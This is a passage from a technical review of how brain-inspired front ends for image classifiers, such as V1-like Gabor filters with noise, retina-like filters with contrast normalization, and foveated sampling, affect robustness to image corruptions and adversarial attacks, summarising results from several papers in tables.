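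The other components also involve trade-offs. Simple cells help most with corruptions, while complex cells help most with attacks. Removing the filters for fine detail improves accuracy by several points on noise and blur, and by 11.5 points on frosted-glass blur, but lowers accuracy on fog by another 9.5 points.

Noise explains only part of the VOneBlock's benefit. When the same kind of noise was added after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, robustness improved by less than half as much as with the full VOneBlock. Noise and V1-like filters therefore work better together than their separate effects would suggest. It is less clear that the filters have to be V1-like, because an ordinary ResNet-50 can adjust its first filters to the noise during training, while a VOneNet's are fixed. A fairer control would combine the same noise with fixed filters that look nothing like V1.

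### Why noise helps

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather et al., 2021) compared how different networks respond to slightly perturbed versions of one image. In an adversarially trained network, the responses stay close together from layer to layer. In a VOneNet they spread out, much as they do in an ordinary network. But the VOneNet's noise also spreads out the responses to the clean image, and when the perturbation is small, the two sets of responses overlap. The later layers have learned to classify noisy responses, so they can handle many of the perturbed ones too.

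Noise can make a perturbation hard to detect in any single unit's response but still detectable across many units, which is one reason larger attacks still succeed. As an invented example, suppose a unit's response has a mean of 0.324 and a standard deviation of 0.57, and an attack raises the mean by 0.05. Someone who saw a single response could correctly judge whether the image had been attacked only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But small shifts in the same direction add up, as in the earlier example of 1,000 neurons. If the attack shifts 10,000 such units together, their average response rises by almost nine times the standard deviation of that average.

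More noise increases the overlap, but it also makes the responses to different categories overlap, which lowers clean accuracy. The same experiments showed this trade-off in a speech-recognition network with noise added after a simulated inner ear, where an intermediate amount gave the best adversarial robustness. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes a similar optimum in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. In the paper's convolutional network, noise worked best in early layers.

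The noise doesn't have to closely follow the biological rule that its variance matches a unit's response. Dapello, Feather and colleagues gave every unit in a version of VOneResNet50 the same amount of noise, and this version performed about as well as the original, both on clean images and under attack.

### Does the front end have to match V1?

In the table of changes above, replacing the measured V1 distributions with uniform ones made almost no difference under attack. Any broad set of Gabor filters within the same limits seems to give similar robustness. Dapello and colleagues also found that VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, although their adversarial robustness is very different. A match to V1, as researchers usually measure it, therefore can't explain most of the gain in adversarial robustness.

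Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They used a smaller network, ResNet18, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and 64 × 64 pixel images. They removed the noise, tested only corruptions, and trained each model four times. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, accuracy was 22.1% for the ordinary network, 23.9% with filters drawn from the measured distributions, and 21.8% with filters drawn from uniform ones. The biological version was more accurate than the uniform one on every corruption type.

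The two sets of results conflict much less than the title suggests. On ImageNet, uniform sampling lowered corruption accuracy by 1.1 points, nearly all of VOneResNet50's 1.2-point advantage over ResNet-50. Both papers therefore support the view that the measured distributions improve accuracy on corrupted images by one or two points. Neither shows that the distributions help against attacks, since they made no clear difference to attack accuracy on ImageNet and Barbulescu and colleagues did not test any attacks. The title's claim, "necessary to improve robustness", is too broad for this evidence.

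Barbulescu and colleagues also looked for the reason. In V1, a neuron's preferred frequency is related to the number of stripes in its receptive field, and almost no neurons combine a very high frequency with a very small field. Uniform sampling produces many filters with this combination. These filters respond strongly, so they influence the later layers heavily, even though the trained network gives similar weights to similar filters in both versions.

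These extra filters hardly detect edges. At this experiment's 32 pixels per degree, a filter with a frequency of 10 cycles per degree and n₁ = 0.1 has a σ₁ of about a third of a pixel, so it roughly copies the value of one pixel, including any noise. Barbulescu and colleagues deny that the biological version is simply a low-pass filter, because both versions contain similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the biological one does better on clean images. But similar numbers don't imply similar influence, and by their own analysis the tiny filters dominate the uniform version. An engineer might get the same benefit by leaving those filters out, without using any neural recordings.

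Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence against strict fidelity in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*. They trained eight versions of the VOneBlock on Tiny ImageNet, again with ResNet18, and then averaged their outputs. The corruption figures here are averages over all 15 types.

| Model | Clean images | Common corruptions |
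|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |
| Standard VOneResNet18 | 52.3% | 24.5% |
| Without noise | 56.0% | 24.1% |
| Simple cells only | 52.8% | 26.4% |
| Complex cells only | 47.9% | 19.2% |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| Middle frequencies only | 49.3% | 30.0% |
| High frequencies only | 54.6% | 22.8% |
| Eight ResNet18s combined | 62.9% | 25.3% |
| Eight standard VOneResNet18s combined | 56.8% | 27.9% |
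| Eight different variants combined | 59.3% | 31.0% |

(The eighth variant, with reduced noise, is not listed separately.)

The version with only middle frequencies, between 2 and 5.6 cycles per degree, is a poorer copy of V1 than the standard model because it lacks most of the range that V1 covers. It is still 5.5 points more accurate on corrupted images, probably because it discards both the finest detail, which noise and blur destroy, and the broadest patterns. Its accuracy on clean images is nearly 10 points lower than ResNet18's.

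Combining the variants in an ensemble avoids that loss of clean accuracy. Baidya and colleagues describe the ensemble as 38% more robust than ResNet18, a relative gain that corresponds to about 8 percentage points. Because any ensemble should bring some improvement, they also tested one ensemble of eight ordinary ResNet18s and another of eight standard VOneResNet18s, with the networks in each differing only in random initialization. Both did worse on corruptions than the mixed ensemble, which shows that the variety of front ends matters. Even so, the middle-frequency network alone comes within a percentage point of the mixed ensemble on corruptions. The other seven networks mostly add clean accuracy, and using all eight takes about eight times the computation.

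Baidya and colleagues tried to avoid the ensemble's extra computation through distillation, training a single network to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities. This worked only partly. A noise-free VOneResNet18 reached 57.8% accuracy on clean images and 26.3% on corrupted ones, but an ordinary ResNet18 and a VOneResNet18 with noise barely improved.

More detailed models of V1 haven't produced a clear gain in robustness to corruptions either. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tested several additional V1-like components on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images. Only one, a form of divisive normalization, raised overall accuracy, from 27.8% to 28.3%. When Piper and colleagues removed the VOneBlock from a larger front end that also simulates the retina, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.8 points and accuracy under weak attacks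 fell by only 2 points.

### Gabor filters without the rest of V1

A fixed layer of Gabor filters can change what a network learns even without noise or complex cells. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added misleading clues to CIFAR-10. In one experiment, every training image contained a single altered pixel whose position and colour depended on the category, so a network could classify the images correctly without using the object. In two others, the clue was a faint noise pattern.

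Standard CNNs relied on a shortcut, a single pixel that indicated the image's category. Their accuracy was almost perfect when the pixel in the test images matched the correct category, but fell to chance or below when it matched a wrong one. Showing the networks ordinary images first did not prevent this.

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced the first layer of VGG-16, another CNN, with 64 fixed Gabor filters. Once each cycle of the filters' stripes spanned at least 4 or 5 pixels, accuracy was about the same whether the single pixel was right, wrong or missing. The same was true of black-and-white speckles, but a third type of noise still had some effect. The results held across a range of filter widths and frequencies, and Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the filters' form matters more than their exact parameters.

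Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped from around 95% to around 70%, partly because the Gabor network received only grey images and used a single frequency at a time. The network also did not learn to recognize shapes from the filters. Malhotra and colleagues point out that it would still use a misleading clue large enough to pass through them. Since the filters work here by removing fine detail, an ordinary blur would probably suppress a single-pixel clue too.

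A network can also learn its own Gabor parameters. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to the first three layers of several CNNs with Gabor filters with learned frequency, width and strength. They used datasets of small images, such as CIFAR-10, and added no noise. The networks became consistently more robust to PGD attacks, with little loss of clean accuracy.

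Their explanation is mathematical. A layer f has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs, so a small L limits how much the layer can amplify a perturbation. Pérez and colleagues derived a formula for L from the Gabor parameters and added a term to the training loss that reduces it. With this term, adversarial accuracy on some networks rose by almost 18% at a budget of 8/255. The term favours ever narrower filters, which in the extreme case shrink to a single point, exactly the kind of filter that V1 lacks and that seemed to hurt on corrupted images.

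## Do retina-like filters and contrast normalization add robustness?

Putting a simulated retina in front of a network typically raises accuracy on corrupted images by two to four percentage points and slightly lowers it on clean ones. In the largest experiment, contrast normalization contributed almost none of the gain, even though it is the part of the retina that should help most with fog and poor light.

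The VOneBlock applies its V1 filters directly to pixels. In an animal, the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) change the signal before it reaches V1. Their cells respond mainly to local contrast and become less sensitive when the scene's overall contrast is high.

### Centre-surround filters and contrast gain control

Light in a small spot excites a typical retinal output cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. The standard model is a difference of Gaussians (DoG), a narrow bell-shaped filter minus a wide one:

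w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − k · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²).

Here r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and the surround, and k is the surround's relative strength. The two parts oppose each other on an evenly lit patch, while at an edge one outweighs the other. The surround suppresses gradual changes in brightness, and the centre, which is a small blur, suppresses the finest detail. The filter therefore passes mostly a middle band of spatial frequencies, much like the band in the VOneBlock variant that did best on corrupted images in Baidya and colleagues' tests.

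Adjusting sensitivity to the contrast of the scene is called contrast gain control. The usual model of it is divisive normalization, which divides each unit's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours:

r_i = x_i^n / (σ^n + Σ_j w_ij x_j^n).

The input to unit i is x_i, the weight w_ij sets how much neighbour j counts, and σ determines how strong the inputs must be before the response levels off. *Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model* (Martos et al., 2025) describes this normalization as a general motif of computation in the cortex.

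If two units include each other and themselves in the pool, with n = 2, σ = 1 and all weights equal to 1, inputs of (3, 4) give responses of 9/26 and 16/26, or 0.346 and 0.615. Doubling the contrast to (6, 8) barely changes the responses, to 0.356 and 0.634, and the second is still 16/9 times the first. But doubling weak inputs from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8) multiplies both responses by 2.5. Normalization therefore makes a network insensitive to contrast only where the inputs are large compared with σ.

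In principle, retina-like filters and contrast normalization should undo many changes in lighting. Suppose fog turns each pixel value x into ax + b, shrinking the differences between pixels by a factor a and adding uniform light b. A filter whose weights sum to zero removes b, and dividing by the local contrast then removes most of the effect of a. Normalization should therefore help with brightness, contrast and fog, but much less with noise and blur, because rescaling can't restore the detail they destroy.

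### How batch and layer normalization differ

Most modern networks already normalize their responses, but over different groups of units. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each filter's outputs and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of images, and at test time it normally uses fixed averages saved from training.

Suppose a filter outputs 3 and 4 at two positions, and batch normalization's saved mean and standard deviation are 3.5 and 0.5. Batch normalization turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), but it turns the doubled pair (6, 8) into (5, 9), which may be far outside the range that later layers were trained on. Layer normalization computes its mean and standard deviation from the current image, so it turns both pairs into (−1, 1). Its output is even more stable than that of divisive normalization. However, layer normalization pools over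 a whole layer, or over all the features of one patch in a transformer, whereas divisive normalization can weight each of a unit's neighbours separately.

The fixed averages in batch normalization are a serious weakness when images are corrupted. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues replaced them with averages from the corrupted test images, which consistently improved 25 popular vision models. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reports that the same kind of correction raised a ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 48.7% on ImageNet-C without retraining, and that a few dozen images are enough for a large gain. Unlike a retina-like stage, this method needs several images with the same corruption, but its 9.5-point gain is a useful baseline for the biological versions.

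### A retina in front of a simulated V1

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a fixed front end called the RetinaBlock, which has two parallel pathways. One imitates midget cells and has three colour channels: red against green, green against red, and blue against yellow. The other has a single channel and imitates parasol cells, which ignore colour and whose responses level off sooner as contrast rises.

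Both pathways first apply light adaptation, which replaces each pixel value x with (x − m)/m, where m is the average brightness of the surrounding region, and then a DoG filter. The parasol pathway then divides each filter output by 0.3 + c, where c is the local contrast, computed as the root mean square of nearby outputs. This form of divisive normalization keeps the output's sign.

Light adaptation corrects exactly for dim light but not for fog, which also requires contrast normalization. For example, two neighbouring regions with values 0.2 and 0.6 have m = 0.4 and adapted values of −0.5 and 0.5. Halving the light gives 0.1 and 0.3, and the adapted values stay the same. Fog with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 changes the original values to 0.5 and 0.7, which adapt to −0.17 and 0.17. The fog halves the difference between the regions in the original pixels but reduces it to a third after adaptation.

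Piper and colleagues trained networks with the RetinaBlock alone and with the RetinaBlock followed by a VOneBlock, a combination they call an EVNet. They used Tiny ImageNet, added no noise and trained each model four times. The "all corruptions" column averages the 15 corruption types.

| Model | Clean images | All corruptions | Fog | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.0% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 19.7% | 14.0% |
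| With VOneBlock | 57.4% | 24.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 14.5% |
| With RetinaBlock | 57.6% | 24.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| With both (EVNet) | 55.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 25.4% | 16.0% |

The EVNet improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions. Piper and colleagues report a relative gain of about 18%, which is 4 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 9.3% to 10.9% on the brightness corruption and from 24.1% to 29.5% on the contrast corruption. The paper's labels for these two seem to be swapped, since brightness is normally one of the mildest corruptions. With VGG16 in place of ResNet18, the EVNet raised average corruption accuracy from 16.8% to 20.4%.

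These results fit the prediction only loosely. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on foggy images, but by 7.6 on pixelated images and 7.3 on one type of noise. The VOneBlock, which has no normalization stage, alone accounted for 2.6 points of the fog gain.

### The same idea at ImageNet scale

In 2025, Piper and colleagues rebuilt the front end for full-size ImageNet images and ResNet-50. They added noise to the retinal stage, put contrast normalization in both pathways, and based light adaptation on the average brightness of the whole image. They also tuned the filters and normalization so that the model's cells matched six measured properties of LGN cells, with P cells corresponding to the midget pathway and M cells to the parasol pathway.

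| Model | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| EVResNet50 | 70.4% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% | 41.9% |

The weather group (snow, frost, fog and brightness) includes two of the corruptions that normalization should handle best, but it is the only group in which accuracy fell, by 5.5 points. The largest gain, 10.4 points, was on noise, which no rescaling can undo. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller CNN, followed the same pattern, with noise accuracy rising from 18.7% to 30.7% and weather accuracy falling from 29.1% to 24.3%. Its clean accuracy fell by nearly 7 points.

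The added noise may partly explain why fog and snow accuracy rose on Tiny ImageNet while weather accuracy fell here. Fog weakens the front end's responses, and when the noise variance matches the response size, weaker responses have a lower signal-to-noise ratio. But image size and the type of light adaptation also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the noise.

EVResNet50 averaged 38.1% accuracy on the five rendition datasets from the VOneBlock tests, one point above VOneResNet50. Under PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 1/255, it scored 38.8%, compared with 30.4% for VOneResNet50 and 0.4% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, the common benchmark budget, EVResNet50 scored only 3.0%.

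Better training data makes the retinal stage nearly redundant for corruptions. Piper and colleagues trained VOneResNet50 with PRIME, the augmentation method from the earlier comparison with the VOneBlock, and it scored 53.4% on corruptions and 44.3% on renditions. With the retinal stage, it scored 53.2% and 44.2%. The retinal stage also lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and raised average accuracy across 12 attacks by 2 points.

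### What each retinal component contributes

Piper and colleagues also removed one component at a time and retrained the network. The attacks here are the six weakest of the 12.

| Version of EVResNet50 | Clean images | Common corruptions | Renditions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.5% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| No P cells | 60.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
| No M cells | 70.3% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 54.0% |
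| No light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% | 37.4% | 55.1% |
| No contrast normalization | 70.7% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No retinal noise | 72.6% | 41.9% | 37.4% | 48.5% |
| No VOneBlock | 71.6% | 42.7% | 38.2% | 51.8% |

Removing contrast normalization changed no reported accuracy by more than 0.3 points, with weather accuracy going from 30.6% to 30.4%. Removing light adaptation had a larger effect, lowering weather accuracy to 29.2% and noise accuracy from 39.6% to 35.2%, so even this stage helped mainly with noise. Retinal noise mattered most for attacks, as noise did in the VOneBlock, although the version without retinal noise had extra noise in the V1 stage to compensate.

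One likely reason contrast normalization has a weak effect is that it is weaker in the P cells, which the network depends on, than in the M cells, which it can do without. On an index of how much responses level off at high contrast, the tuned P cells score 0.20 and the M cells 0.41. Real P cells score about 0.10, so a faithful copy of the LGN has little normalization in its colour channels. A front end designed only to handle fog would use much stronger normalization.

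Contrast normalization made the model more like a brain but no more robust. V1 neurons often respond less to a pattern when it extends beyond their receptive field, and the model's score for matching this behaviour fell from 0.61 to 0.37 without normalization. Removing the P cells raised the network's shape bias from 49% to 78%, which is closer to human behaviour, but lowered its accuracy on every kind of test in the table. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's outline when the image gives it another object's texture.

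### Normalization elsewhere in the network

Results from other networks with divisive normalization are more encouraging, but harder to attribute to the normalization itself. Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added it at the V1 stage of a VOneNet. Averaged over corruptions, the network's accuracy was 18% higher in relative terms than the standard network's, and its clean accuracy was 99% as high.

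If the standard network scored 22%, as ResNet18 does on corrupted Tiny ImageNet, a relative gain of 18% would be about 4 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of normalization from that of the VOneBlock, which added one or two points in similar tests. In the 2023 study of V1-like components, adding divisive normalization separately raised the score by only half a point.

The evidence that normalization helps recognition in general is better. *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* (Miller, Chung and Miller, 2022) found that divisive normalization improved performance most when combined with batch, group or layer normalization, so it does something that those standard methods do not. *Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2021) found that a learned version raised the accuracy of a small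 CNN trained on 100 ImageNet categories and reduced the number of examples it needed. Neither result is much evidence about robustness to fog or noise.

The clearest support for the prediction about fog comes from semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a category such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. In *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation with application in cityscapes*, Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022) added divisive normalization to U-Net, a standard segmentation network. They tested it on the street scenes of Cityscapes and on a version with artificial fog. The normalized network did better on both, and its advantage grew steadily as the weather got worse. They attribute the advantage to responses that vary less with local contrast and lighting. Unlike the fixed LGN model, this network normalizes inside the layers that learn the task.

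### Sparse contrast images for night driving

A simpler approach subtracts the surround without dividing by contrast. In *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) blur an image five times in succession, average the five blurred copies and subtract the average from the original. They do this in ordinary colour, opponent colours or greyscale. The result is close to zero in smooth regions.

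Five segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes were tested on real street scenes at night and in bad weather. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories. On night scenes from Zurich, greyscale contrast images raised DeepLabv3+'s score from 7.6% to 18.4% and Mask2Former's from 18.2% to 26.2%. On Cityscapes itself, DeepLabv3+'s score barely dropped, but Mask2Former's fell from 77.4% to 73.9%.

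The next table covers ACDC, a dataset of street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. For each test, it shows the best of the three contrast versions.

| Network | Fog, colour image | Fog, contrast image | All conditions, colour image | All conditions, contrast image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 39.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% | 34.6% |
| UPerNet | 45.4% | 46.5% | 25.7% | 29.2% |
| Mask2Former | 64.7% | 63.8% | 42.1% | 46.8% |
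| SegFormer | 63.7% | 57.8% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| InternImage | 84.1% | 81.4% | 72.0% | 68.4% |

Stracke and colleagues' results don't support their claim that contrast images help in fog across architectures. The network with the lowest starting score gained 11 points in fog, but SegFormer lost 6 and InternImage lost 3. InternImage, by far the most accurate of the five networks, did better with ordinary colour images in fog, rain and snow.

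Converting the images to greyscale also accounts for much of the benefit at night. On a smaller version of DeepLabv3+, this step alone raised the Zurich score from 9.6% to 17.1%, and contrast extraction added only another 2 points. In fog, plain greyscale scored 47.2%, contrast images 44.9% and colour images 36.1%. Stracke and colleagues report that plain greyscale beat greyscale contrast at night in all the other networks, so for most of these networks, discarding unreliable colour helped more at night than imitating retinal cells did.

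Results on small images are closer to what the theory predicts. In a test on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the standard corruptions to small images in 100 categories, contrast images improved a ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier on fog, brightness and contrast. They did not help with pixelation, JPEG compression or some kinds of blur.

The sparse part of the method is mainly for efficiency. Zeroing the 70% of values closest to zero lowered Mask2Former's Cityscapes score from 73.5% to 72.2% with opponent colours, and from 77.4% to 25.7% with ordinary colour images. A camera that discarded these values on the chip could use less power and send less data, but zeroing them did little to improve accuracy at night.

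### Smoothing through gap junctions

Neighbouring photoreceptors are connected by gap junctions, channels that let electric current flow directly between cells. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of these cells, one per pixel. The voltage V_i of each cell follows

c dV_i/dt = −g_L(V_i − E_L) + Σ_j g(V_j − V_i) + I_i.

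The first term pulls the voltage back to its resting value E_L, and I_i is the current produced by light. The middle term moves current from cells with a higher voltage to neighbours with a lower one, which evens out differences between adjacent pixels. Yue and colleagues simulate 300 milliseconds, take each cell's peak voltage and rescale the results to between 0 and 1. The filter is therefore close to a blur followed by a contrast stretch over the whole image.

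Yue and colleagues tested a retina-like filter on greyscale 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images, placing it in front of ResNet-50, VGG19 and Inception V3. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the filtered networks reached accuracies of 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6%, respectively. Compressing the images as JPEGs or reducing the number of brightness levels instead gave only about 10%. Adding random black and white pixels to the training images raised the filtered networks' accuracies to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%. An unprotected network reaches 89% without an attack.

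These scores do not measure white-box robustness, because Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation without the filter and then applied the filter to the result. With noisy training, ResNet-50 also did better against 30 steps of PGD (83.1%) than against a single gradient step with half the budget (75.7%), which is a warning sign because the PGD attack should be much stronger.

Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a 600-step recurrent network so that gradients could pass through it. Attacks that used these gradients eliminated the robustness. They acknowledge that the filter probably masks the true gradient, but suggest that the brain may benefit in a similar way because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. The defence still fails, because an attacker who knows the filter can simulate it without feedback from the network. They also did not test an ordinary blur as a baseline,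 so it is unclear whether gap junctions do anything that a blur would not.

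## Does sampling an image like a retina, sharp at the centre, help?

Foveated networks resist very small adversarial perturbations better than ordinary networks do, but much of the gain comes from changes other than foveation, such as noise added during training, lower resolution or averaging over several views. They do much worse under attack than adversarially trained networks.

The fovea is the small central part of the retina where vision is sharpest. Sharpness falls with eccentricity, the distance from the point of gaze, and people compensate by moving their eyes. The front ends described so far process every part of an image the same way.

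### Blurring, sampling and looking

Papers on foveation combine three operations that could affect robustness in different ways. The first blurs the image more with distance from the point of gaze, which removes detail but leaves the number of pixels unchanged. The second samples fewer points further from the point of gaze, so the network receives less data and the centre usually looks enlarged. The third chooses where to place the sharp region, and many models do this several times per image and combine the predictions.

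Blur weakens the fine patterns that make up many perturbations. Sparse sampling discards any changes the attacker made to the skipped pixels, but an attacker who knows the sampling points can concentrate on the pixels that are kept. With several fixations (points of gaze), one perturbation has to work for several views at once.

Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025) tested blur and sampling separately in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, but they measured object learning, not robustness. They trained networks on unlabelled video so that successive frames produced similar responses, then trained a simple classifier on those responses. On CORe50, a set of first-person videos of objects, one ResNet18 scored 60.8% with ordinary frames, 61.3% with peripheral blur, 63.4% with an enlarged centre and 64.1% with both. Enlarging the centre also helped with objects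 on a plain black background, with no clutter to suppress. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from making the objects look bigger, which ordinary cropping can also do.

### Sampling by cortical magnification

A model that samples unevenly needs a rule for how quickly the points thin out, and V1 provides one. V1 devotes far more of its surface to the centre of gaze than to the periphery. The cortical magnification function M(r) describes how much distance along the cortex corresponds to one degree of visual angle at eccentricity r. A common form is

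M(r) = 1/(r + a),

where a smaller a, in degrees, gives more of the cortex to the centre. Adding up M from the centre outwards gives the cortical distance w:

w(r) = ∫₀ʳ ds/(s + a) = ln((r + a)/a).

With a = 0.5 degrees, the first degree gets ln(1.5/0.5) = ln 3 = 1.10 units of cortex. The degree from 9 to 10 gets ln(10.5/9.5) = 0.10, about an eleventh as much.

We place the samples at equal steps in w and convert them back to eccentricities with r = a(eʷ − 1). If the image extends 8 degrees from the centre, w runs from 0 to ln 17 = 2.83. Four equal steps put points at 0, 0.5, 1.6, 3.7 and 8 degrees, so each gap is about twice the one before. If the spacing between neighbouring points is also to be the same in every direction, the number of points per unit area must fall as 1/(r + a)². The sampling density at the centre is then 400 times the density at 9.5 degrees.

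*FOVI* (Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle, 2026) builds a foveated vision interface on this rule. It adjusts the number of points on each ring around the centre to keep the local spacing even. The older log-polar method uses the same number on every ring, which makes the spacing uneven and distorts the filters. FOVI's points don't form a rectangular grid, so an ordinary convolution can't process them. FOVI lays them out on a curved surface, where they are evenly spaced, and connects each unit to its k nearest points. It then adapts one learned filter to every neighbourhood. A filter for vertical edges therefore detects vertical edges everywhere, but covers a larger area in the periphery.

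Blauch and colleagues gave an AlexNet-like CNN about 4,096 samples from each 256 × 256 image, a sixteenth of the pixels, and averaged its logits over up to 20 random fixations near the centre. Accuracy on ImageNet was highest with an intermediate degree of foveation (a = 0.5) and lower with either much stronger foveation or nearly uniform sampling. The nearly uniform version had the same number of samples and fixations, so neither averaging nor low resolution explains the difference. They suggest that this degree of foveation suits the position and size of objects in ImageNet photographs. They measured accuracy and the amount of computation, but not robustness, both in these experiments and in those where they fitted FOVI to a pretrained transformer.

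One advantage of log-polar sampling is that it turns zooming and rotation into shifts, which a CNN handles well. If a point is at distance r from the centre, enlarging the image by a factor s moves it from ln r to ln r + ln s. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports better robustness to these changes, but mainly for objects already centred in the image, and says that broader claims about robustness need more work.

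### Five fixations with and without a fovea

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020), an early test of foveation as a defence against adversarial attacks, compared two designs. The "retinal" model samples the image densely near the fixation point and sparsely elsewhere, then feeds the warped image to a ResNet. The "cortical" model crops four nested squares, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes each to 40 × 40 pixels and processes them in separate branches. Both models average their logits over five fixations.

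The main control averages an ordinary ResNet's logits over five plain crops. It scored 61.3% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 59.5% for a single view, 62.9% for the retinal model and 56.3% for the cortical one.

Reddy and colleagues attacked the models with PGD, usually for five steps, and passed the gradient through the resampling. For L∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two designs improved accuracy by about 0% to 30% over the better baseline, depending on the attack. The advantage disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, both designs did worse than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy was close to zero at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

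Further controls on ten ImageNet categories help to separate the causes:

- Shrinking the crops uniformly and enlarging them again made the network less robust than the best baseline, so discarding pixels isn't enough.
- Blurring the crops helped slightly.
- Using only the largest of the cortical model's four squares, shrunk to 40 × 40, helped more but did not match the full model.

Reddy and colleagues therefore attribute the retinal model's gain to uneven sampling, and part of the cortical model's gain to the combination of scales. They think uneven sampling helps the retinal model by making it learn larger features, but they did not test this.

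### Blur and colour loss in R-Blur

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, kept all the pixels and made them less informative further from the fixation. Their method, R-Blur, adds random noise to the image and then makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs each copy at every pixel with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is

σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − D).

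W is the image width in pixels and D is the estimated sharpness of vision at a given pixel. With W = 224, a sharpness of 0.5 gives a σ of 5.6 pixels, and the strongest blur in the experiments is 10.9 pixels. R-Blur then mixes the colour and grey copies, giving colour more weight near the fixation point and grey more weight in the periphery.

During training, the fixations are random. At test time, the network averages its logits over five fixations chosen by DeepGaze-III, a model that predicts where people look. Shah and Raj tested R-Blur on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Ecoset (1.4 million images in 565 everyday categories) and Ecoset-10 (Ecoset's ten largest categories). Their main attack was 25 steps of APGD, one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack.

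Shah, Kashaf and Raj report these accuracies under L∞ attacks in the conference version of the paper. Each cell gives the ordinary ResNet's accuracy, then R-Blur's.

| Dataset | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56%, 84% | 18%, 77% | 0%, 57% |
| Ecoset-10 | 27%, 81% | 2%, 70% | 0%, 44% |
| Ecoset | 3%, 44% | 0%, 26% | 0%, 6% |
| ImageNet | 0%, 35% | 0%, 18% | 0%, 2% |

R-Blur is much more effective with ten categories than with hundreds. On ImageNet, it has almost no robustness to perturbations of 2/255, half the size commonly used in benchmarks.

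The abstract reports "up to 25% higher accuracy on perturbed data". This is a gain in percentage points, and the perturbed data include both attacks and common corruptions, which the next table separates for ImageNet. The attack column averages accuracy over L∞ and L2 attacks. "Five random views" means a ResNet that averages its logits over five randomly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image.

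| Model | Clean images | Common corruptions | APGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| Five random views | 68.3% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| Retinal resampling | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

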